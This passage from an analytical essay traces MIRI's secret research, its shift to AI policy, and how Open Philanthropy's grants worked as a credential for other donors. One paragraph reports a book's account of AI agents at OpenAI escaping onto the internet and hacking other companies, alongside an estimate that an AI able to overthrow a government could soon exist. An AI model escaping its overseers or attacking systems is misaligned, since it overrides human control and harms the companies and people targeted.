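The policy mainly affected a set of projects that MIRI had started in 2017 to look for an alternative to gradient descent. Programmers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting a huge number of internal values to reduce the network's errors. The resulting system may work very well, but its designers can't easily tell how. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose results people could understand and direct. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming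 language Haskell, and Soares thought good engineers could speed up this work in a way they could not speed up Agent Foundations.

He described the aim of both programmes as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he had been confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by 20 he had learned the better concepts mathematicians had worked out and was no longer confused. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Anna Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

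Soares favored secrecy partly because MIRI was in a hurry and explaining half-formed ideas took time. He compared these ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share.

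The most important reason was that a discovery about safety might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to publish a discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the development of machine learning. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so he favoured caution.

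He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers, get criticism from outside, and raise money from donors who could not see what they were paying for. He said that MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because funding was less of a constraint than before. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had presumably helped ease that constraint.

Donors could not tell whether there was anything valuable to hide. The same had been true in 2011, when the Singularity Institute's staff used a similar argument to explain their lack of patents and products. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had not been excited about logical induction, so they would probably have doubted the new research too if they had seen it.

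### MIRI's own verdict

In December 2020, ten months after the date of Open Philanthropy's largest grant, Soares publicly reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the part of the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried the idea out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. They gave up partly because progress was too slow compared with how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

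Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year. It had received roughly $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

A funder that backs projects with a low chance of success has to expect some to fail, and one failure is not evidence that the grant was a mistake. The failure also isn't evidence that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had read different work. Open Philanthropy had published no estimate of the new project's chances, so outsiders cannot compare its expectations with the result.

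MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about almost every other proposal for making advanced AI safe. In a new strategy published in January 2024, MIRI wrote that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the main difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that safety research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

From 2023, MIRI's main objective was to persuade governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. Its second was to explain the danger to the public, and research came third. MIRI said it made the change mainly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a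 note added to the new strategy. She said that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should do more experimental work to inform regulators and AI companies.

By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a team working on how governments could monitor and halt AI development. It still supported what it called a small amount of technical safety research (MIRI 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI expected its spending for the year to total $7.1 million and expected to need about $8 million in 2026. Of that, it budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, now mostly on governance. According to MIRI, its output in 2026 included policy memos and AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis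 about AI.

MIRI also held a fundraiser in 2025, its first in six years. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, added $1.6 million. The total was well short of the $6 million target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

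Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. He and Cari Tuna had supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, but MIRI thanked him personally and did not mention Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called. MIRI was now raising money mainly for communications and policy, so the gift is not good evidence of a late change of mind about Agent Foundations. MIRI's undiplomatic communication had been one of Open Philanthropy's main reservations in 2016.

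A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its past projects, with their costs and results. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that in his own opinion the Agent Foundations team was "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He thought a later research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He added that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money.

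That answer is honest, and it would have saved Open Philanthropy a good deal of work in 2016. But like Karnofsky in 2012, a donor given this answer has to trust the people, because there is no particular result to check.

### What became of the reviewed papers

Open Philanthropy reviewed five pieces of work in 2016. By the end of 2017, the theorem-proving paper and a short version of the logical induction paper had appeared at conferences. MIRI had also submitted a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, under the name Vadim Kosoy. She and Alex Appel revised her work on the same idea and published it in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

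In 2018, Soares listed logical induction among MIRI's contributions, and the theorem-proving work among the smaller results. He did not list *Inductive Coherence* or *Asymptotic Convergence*, the two papers that had led to logical induction.

MIRI's researchers kept using the ideas. In 2020 Abram Demski wrote "Radical Probabilism", which he described as partly an explanation of logical induction, though he thought it pointed to an important change of perspective. Kosoy and Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering. *Asymptotic Convergence* had left a similar problem open, since its method required one of the available forecasters to be optimal already. Soares said that while working on something else he had found a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor, and he promised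 a paper soon, or at least eventually.

All of these people were MIRI staff or associates. Their use of the ideas is some evidence that the ideas were fruitful, but it would be much stronger evidence if researchers with no connection to MIRI had needed them. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction", and said they were not supposed to. He thought the theorem mattered because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any sensible theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

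Soares also apologised that every paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of saying what he had been confused about beforehand. Several of the 2016 reviewers had complained that they couldn't see why MIRI's problems mattered. If Soares was right, this was partly the fault of the papers. That makes MIRI's claim that the reviewers had missed the point more believable, but it also means that they had read the papers correctly.

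### How AI was built

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers predicted that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Ten years later, much of the condition has come true. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace. They have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but few people would now call it far-fetched that they might by 2036. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median answer was that AGI was nine years away. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

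The prediction also looks right so far. No leading AI company is known to build or check its models with logical induction or with proofs that assume inaccessible cardinals. Soares had accepted this reasoning in 2018, when he wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He had also hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, but MIRI gave up its own attempt to do that in 2020.

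Research that started from machine learning came into use much sooner. Patel credits Christiano with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. This method is related to the approach that Daniel Dewey had considered more promising than MIRI's, but it is cruder because it can reward an answer that people like without checking each step of the reasoning behind it. Dewey had correctly argued that work close to existing AI research would probably apply to whatever people built first.

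Christiano told Patel that better training methods would help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent AI under control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and hacked other companies in July. Events like these make MIRI's pessimism look more justified than it did in 2016, but they don't strengthen the case for its theorems, because nobody has shown that the theorems could have prevented them.

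Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that MIRI's argument had hardly changed although the technology had. She pointed out that today's systems learn from human writing, which might give them some human values. Sabien replied that Yudkowsky's case had never depended on the type of AI, and that deep learning made things worse because nobody designs the system piece by piece. He may be right about the danger, but a solution still has to suit the type of AI being built, and the advisers had doubted MIRI's solution.

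How much credit they deserve depends on how surprising the outcome was. Dewey had given MIRI's theoretical research about a 10% chance of helping significantly. An enthusiast might have given it 50%. If the research has failed, that outcome was 90% likely on Dewey's view and 50% likely on the enthusiast's. Someone who had trusted both equally should now give Dewey's view a weight of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, a modest increase from 50%. The research also still has some time to prove useful.

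### The people who judged it

The advisers went on to much more influential positions. Christiano led safety research at OpenAI and then at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, a leading AI company. Amodei runs it, and Karnofsky later went to work there.

Steinhardt became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research he would lead. Dewey investigated the grant. Steinhardt had been one of the people who judged MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and in 2013 he had told Yudkowsky that he preferred the kind of machine learning research the grant supported.

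Money may soon also flow from the AI industry to Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations likely to handle most of the donations if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

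## How a grant came to work as a credential

Open Philanthropy expected other donors to read something into its grants to MIRI, and chose the sums partly for that reason. A grant can work as a credential in three steps:

1. Donors and possible recruits cannot judge MIRI's mathematics themselves.
2. A funder with a reputation for careful investigation judges it and publishes the result.
3. The donors and recruits act on the fact of the grant, or on its size, and pay little attention to the funder's reservations.

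The second step certainly happened. The other two need evidence, because some donors could follow at least part of the mathematics, and a donor who reads the reservations may decide to give less.

### How MIRI described the grants

MIRI was frank about the reservations when it announced the $500,000 grant, but less consistent ten days later, when it opened its yearly fundraiser (MIRI, 2016). The appeal on its website listed the grant among three major developments of the past three weeks and mentioned the strong chance of renewal, but not the reservations. The version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated that the grant was not a full endorsement and discussed the disagreement at some length. Forum readers were probably the most likely to have seen the reviews already.

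In December, MIRI added a note to both pages that pointed donors to "external endorsements" by Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and an investment analyst, Ben Hoskin. "Endorsements" was too strong a word for what Dewey and Beckstead had written. Their comments came from a list of staff suggestions that Open Philanthropy said "shouldn't be taken as outright recommendations", and Dewey had quoted in full his employer's doubts about MIRI's research. Both men had also worked on the grant, so they were hardly external to it.

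Otherwise, MIRI usually told donors about the criticisms and reservations. In March 2017, MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) told supporters that the reviews had been "generally quite critical". When it announced the $3.75 million grant that November, MIRI quoted Open Philanthropy's statement that it was still sceptical. In the fundraising appeal that followed, MIRI (2017) included the grant in a budget calculation, which showed that if it grew as planned, its reserves and the next $1.25 million instalment would leave it with about nine months of expenses at the start of 2019.

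### The 2016 fundraiser

MIRI set out to raise $750,000 between 16 September and 31 October 2016, just after announcing its largest grant so far. If the grant was a powerful credential, its effect would likely have shown in this fundraiser.

With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000. A late rush brought the total to $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of the target. The previous year, *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) had reported $631,957 from 263 donors, and MIRI had then held a second drive in the winter. In 2016 it planned only one drive, so it had expected to raise more than in a normal summer.

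Soares suggested several possible reasons why donors were holding back, if they were, including that they expected Open Philanthropy to meet MIRI's funding needs or had read its decision as a hint to give less. Gregory Lewis, the critic who had bet against a more favourable review, suspected that a mixed verdict from a large and respected organisation had made some of MIRI's supporters less enthusiastic. If Lewis was right, the funder's opinion did influence donors, but they had noticed its reservations, so the credential worked against MIRI.

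MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) favored a more ordinary explanation, that donors who usually gave in winter were waiting until then. Donations in December supported this. MIRI received about $430,000 that month, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, although it had run winter fundraisers in both of those years and ran none in 2016. By 22 December it had made up the $160,000. MIRI thought the money came mostly from existing supporters who had waited, rather than from new ones, though it acknowledged that the four public recommendations might have influenced some of them.

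The whole year makes a better test, because MIRI had forecast that it would raise between $1.6 million and $2 million in 2016, not counting Open Philanthropy. It raised $2,285,200, or $1,785,200 without the grant, which is near the middle of that range. So on balance the grant neither brought in nor drove away much other money, though it may have attracted some donors and put off others.

Peter (2016) wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on his investment blog, that gifts from MIRI's usual sources had "stagnated" even though concern about AI had become respectable. He was about right. Excluding Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI raised 13% more than in 2015, but that total included $300,000 from one donor, Blake Borgeson, who gave it before MIRI announced the grant. Excluding his gift as well, MIRI raised 6% less than in 2015.

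Peter's explanation was that MIRI had once benefited from a sense that there were two tribes, one worried about AI and the other promoting it, because supporters gave to help their side. By late 2016 he saw no clear line between MIRI and mainstream researchers, and several new organisations were competing for the same money. He gave MIRI a modest sum himself, his first since 2009, partly because he did not want charities to learn that picking enemies raises money. If he was right, an organisation that becomes respectable may lose some of its keenest supporters while it wins over more cautious ones. He credited the change mostly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which looked academic enough for people to cite without embarrassment. The book therefore also served as a credential, independently of Open Philanthropy.

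### What the four recommenders relied on

Open Philanthropy said the explanations in the staff suggestions that included Dewey's and Beckstead's were brief and informal, and that it did not expect them to persuade anyone who did not already trust the writer's judgement. It was openly offering its staff's judgement as a credential.

Dewey took most of his reasons from the grant write-up, such as MIRI's pessimism about standard safety methods and its ability to use more money straight away. He added that no other organisation concentrated so fully on catastrophes from advanced AI, and that MIRI was unusually good at pursuing whatever it believed would work best, although he disagreed with it about what that was. He warned directly against the third step, asking individual donors to make up their own minds and writing that he "wouldn't recommend interpreting Open Phil's funding as decisive evidence".

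Beckstead relied more on other people's judgment. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom he trusted a great deal on this subject, had told him that the 2016 grant should have been larger, though he noted that both had some connection to MIRI. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic, but he gave a lot of weight to having a couple of serious advocates. He also expected the unenthusiastic people to say less in public, which can make a divided group look united to anyone counting endorsements. Beckstead ranked MIRI above the Future of Humanity Institute, where he used to work, mainly because MIRI seemed shorter of money.

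Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at that institute, had talked with MIRI's staff several times over about three years and had read a fraction of their work. He partly agreed with Open Philanthropy's criticisms. He had changed his mind mostly because of developments elsewhere in the field. Other groups were now building links with mainstream AI research and needed people more than money, while MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. He also had a personal reason to trust MIRI when it could not explain itself. He used to think decision theory had little to do with AI safety, and MIRI's researchers repeatedly failed to convince him otherwise before succeeding more than a year later. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in the grant decision, gave to MIRI that year for very similar reasons.

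The fourth recommender, Hoskin (2016), tried to judge MIRI without relying on the credential. For *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, he read the year's papers from the main organisations working on AI risk and compared their output with their budgets. He admitted that he "didn't really follow the maths" in *Inductive Coherence*, and that he spent little time on *Asymptotic Convergence* because MIRI had told readers that logical induction had largely replaced it. He thought *Logical Induction* was very impressive. He was more confident that the Future of Humanity Institute's work would be useful, but believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped. He decided to give to both, and somewhat more to MIRI.

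Hoskin also criticized Open Philanthropy's review for not comparing MIRI with any other organisation, which meant donors could not use it to decide where to give. He also thought that asking for papers by newer staff was probably a mistake. Stock analysts worry that a company may use a small, growing business to distract from a weak core business, and a research group might likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders produce less.

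None of the four told donors to give because Open Philanthropy had given, and all of them knew about its reservations. This is evidence against the third step among well-informed people, but weaker evidence about donors who read only the four's conclusions.

Such donors could easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that each independent endorsement doubles the odds that MIRI's work is valuable, and that a donor starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the grant and the four recommendations were all independent, they would raise the odds to 32 to 9, or 78%. But the grant and the recommendations by Dewey and Beckstead came from one investigation. If those three count as a single endorsement, the odds rise only to 8 to 9, or 47%.

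Lewis, who had been one of MIRI's harshest critics, is the best example of someone treating Open Philanthropy's opinion as a credential. He lost his bet with Shulman, presumably because of the 2017 grant, and Shulman directed the $1,000 to MIRI. Lewis wrote that the result implied MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had thought. In 2016 he had asked for good papers and recognition from other researchers, and had doubted that more explanation from MIRI would change his mind. The new evidence behind the 2017 grant was a review that Open Philanthropy never published, so he had to trust what the funder said about it.

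### Income before and after

MIRI published its income each year. The figures for 2017 and 2018 are from its *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019), and MIRI later made small corrections to some of the counts.

| Year | Total raised | From Open Philanthropy | From everyone else | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | none | $1,584,109 | 491 |
| 2016 | $2,285,200 | $500,000 | $1,785,200 | 571 |
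| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $1,250,000 | $4,599,500 | 745 |
| 2018 | $5.1 million | $1.4 million | $3.7 million | 637 |

Much of the growth in donations to MIRI in 2017 may have come from rising cryptocurrency prices rather than from the credential. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, but about 42% of MIRI's income in 2017 was in cryptocurrency, whose price had soared. Without the cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI raised about $2.1 million, roughly 20% more than in 2016. The largest cryptocurrency gift, worth $1.01 million, arrived in May, five months before the second grant.

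The December fundraiser came just after MIRI announced that grant. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. Two-thirds of this was cryptocurrency, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, and about $850,000 was ordinary money. A year later, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), 348 donors gave $951,817, with only about 6% from cryptocurrency holders and about $895,000 from everyone else. Ordinary donors therefore gave about as much in both years, and most of the 2017 total depended on the price of Bitcoin and Ether. The grant may have impressed cryptocurrency holders too, but MIRI credited the boom.

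Donors also had reasons to give that did not depend on trusting anyone's judgement. A group of professional poker players matched gifts to MIRI up to $300,000 in December 2017. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy's increased support was conditional on MIRI finding the other half of its budget elsewhere. A donor who already liked MIRI could therefore help it keep the larger sum. When giving rises after a conditional grant, the reason may be the condition rather than donors treating the grant as a credential.

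The institute's revenue shows no sign of a collapse after GiveWell's refusal in 2012, though it should have fallen if donors followed the evaluator. Tax filings collected by Civic Intelligence show that revenue rose from $946,356 in 2011 to $1,633,946 in 2012 and $1,722,383 in 2013. These figures make the institute's position look somewhat better than it was, because revenue can include conference income as well as gifts, and a third of the contributions in 2013 came from one cryptocurrency donation by Jed McCaleb. Karnofsky had posted his essay on LessWrong, where many readers had followed the institute for years and had their own opinion of it.

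Regular supporters provided most of the money in 2016 as well. MIRI calculated that it kept 89% of its 2015 donors' giving, measured in dollars, compared with an American average of 46%. That implies that about $1.4 million of the $1.8 million it raised outside Open Philanthropy came from people who had also given in 2015, before Open Philanthropy had given MIRI anything. The grant may have reassured some of these people or attracted some of the other donors, but the accounts do not support the idea that it transformed MIRI's fundraising. Its largest measurable effect was the money itself, which made up 20% to 30% of MIRI's income in each of the three years.

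### Recruits

There is less evidence about recruits. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, two of the researchers MIRI hired in 2017, had already worked with it and could judge its mathematics for themselves. MIRI added three research staff in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, but did not say what had persuaded any of them to join.

Applications to a summer programme that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality rose from 50 in 2017 to more than 170 in 2018. The grant and the growing interest in AI safety may both have contributed. MIRI was also spending much more on recruitment. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and spent about $170,000 on nine interns, whom it could now pay more competitively. A large grant helps attract staff by funding their pay, regardless of what they think of the funder's judgement.

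### A small community

The donors, recommenders and reviewers knew one another. A donor looking for an outside opinion in December 2016 would have found four recommenders from two closely related organisations. Hoskin had been an intern at the Singularity Institute, and the other three had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of closeness in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which examines four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. MIRI's fundraising fits this description quite well, because its appeal,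 two of the recommendations and most of the public argument about its research appeared on the same forum.

Their analysis describes a community but does not measure how much one funder's opinion changes what other people give. Close ties also do not prove that an opinion is wrong, and Lewis's attack on MIRI and Hoskin's complaints about Open Philanthropy appeared on the same forum. The danger is that people with close ties may share a blind spot, as Wei Dai had suspected of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

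Members of the field had their own explanation for relying on one another. Anna Salamon, replying to Cotton-Barratt, used the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea that a young science has no shared framework, so even good work cannot yet win general recognition. She thought AI safety was at this stage and that researchers should therefore have secure funding and follow their own interests, because funders usually understand a problem less well than the people working on it.

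Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this, but thought that researchers should still put a lot of effort into explaining their work, because they often discover that they have not understood something when they try to explain it. Salamon accepted that for work already under way, but she did not want people to choose only problems that would be easy to explain later.

Her argument is reasonable as advice to researchers, but it leaves donors in a difficult position. If nobody can yet recognise good work reliably, neither a funder's grant nor the researchers' confidence is a good guide to it. Donors then have to decide which people to trust, the question Karnofsky started with in 2011.

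### When officers overrule reviewers

Public agencies also let officials depart from reviewers' advice. At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, outside experts score the proposals, but programme directors can recommend projects that did not get the best scores. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that the directors preferred proposals on which the experts disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea.

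Suppose four reviewers each give one proposal 4 out of 5, and another proposal gets 5, 5, 2 and 2. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so a ranking by average score would favour the first. A director who wants a breakthrough may prefer the second, because two experts saw something exceptional in it and the agency can tolerate some failures. ARPA-E aims to find technologies that would transform the energy industry, but ranking by average score tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes.

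Open Philanthropy likewise gave great weight to one enthusiast among doubters in 2017, and the ARPA-E study suggests that this was not an odd way to choose. The study does not show that the choice was good, because an engineer can measure whether a new battery stores more energy, while nobody had an agreed measure of progress towards safe AI. ARPA-E also sets technical milestones and can end projects that fall behind, so a director's mistake need not last long. The grants to MIRI were for general support.

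ARPA-E's directors also choose among competing proposals that reviewers have already scored. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI in isolation, as Hoskin complained, and received the decisive review separately from the others. It therefore needed other safeguards more, but these weakened as the grants grew.

| Safeguard | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of personal ties | Published with the grant | Open Philanthropy had ended the practice in August | Committee members not named |
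| Published reasons | A long write-up | A short write-up | A few sentences each |
| Outside reviewers | Eight academics, most of their reviews published | One new reviewer, review not published | No new review mentioned |
| Later checks | Planned after two years | No reassessment published | No reassessment published |

Open Philanthropy's disclosure of the ties in 2016 did not remove them, but it was useful because Hoskin could not otherwise have objected. He called that part of the write-up "painful to read", because he thought analysts should not share a house with the people they assess or date their colleagues. MIRI's staff also read the write-ups of the 2016 and 2019 grants before publication. This is a good way to catch factual errors, but it does not check the funder's judgement and may discourage blunt criticism.

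The missing reassessment mattered most, because a funder that backs a minority opinion has to look again to learn whether it was right. MIRI did some of this work itself by publishing yearly predictions of its progress on each research topic and later grading the results from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress. No topic did better than predicted in 2018. MIRI had predicted a 3 both for its public research on decision theory and for its work on how an agent can model a world that contains it, but it gave the first a 2 and the second a 1.

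Few organisations publish grades like these, but donors could not use them to judge MIRI as a whole. MIRI warned that the grades did not represent its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than it had expected. It had been moving towards more private research since early 2017, months before Open Philanthropy awarded the $3.75 million. MIRI did not publish predictions for 2019, because it could no longer tell how much of its work it would disclose.
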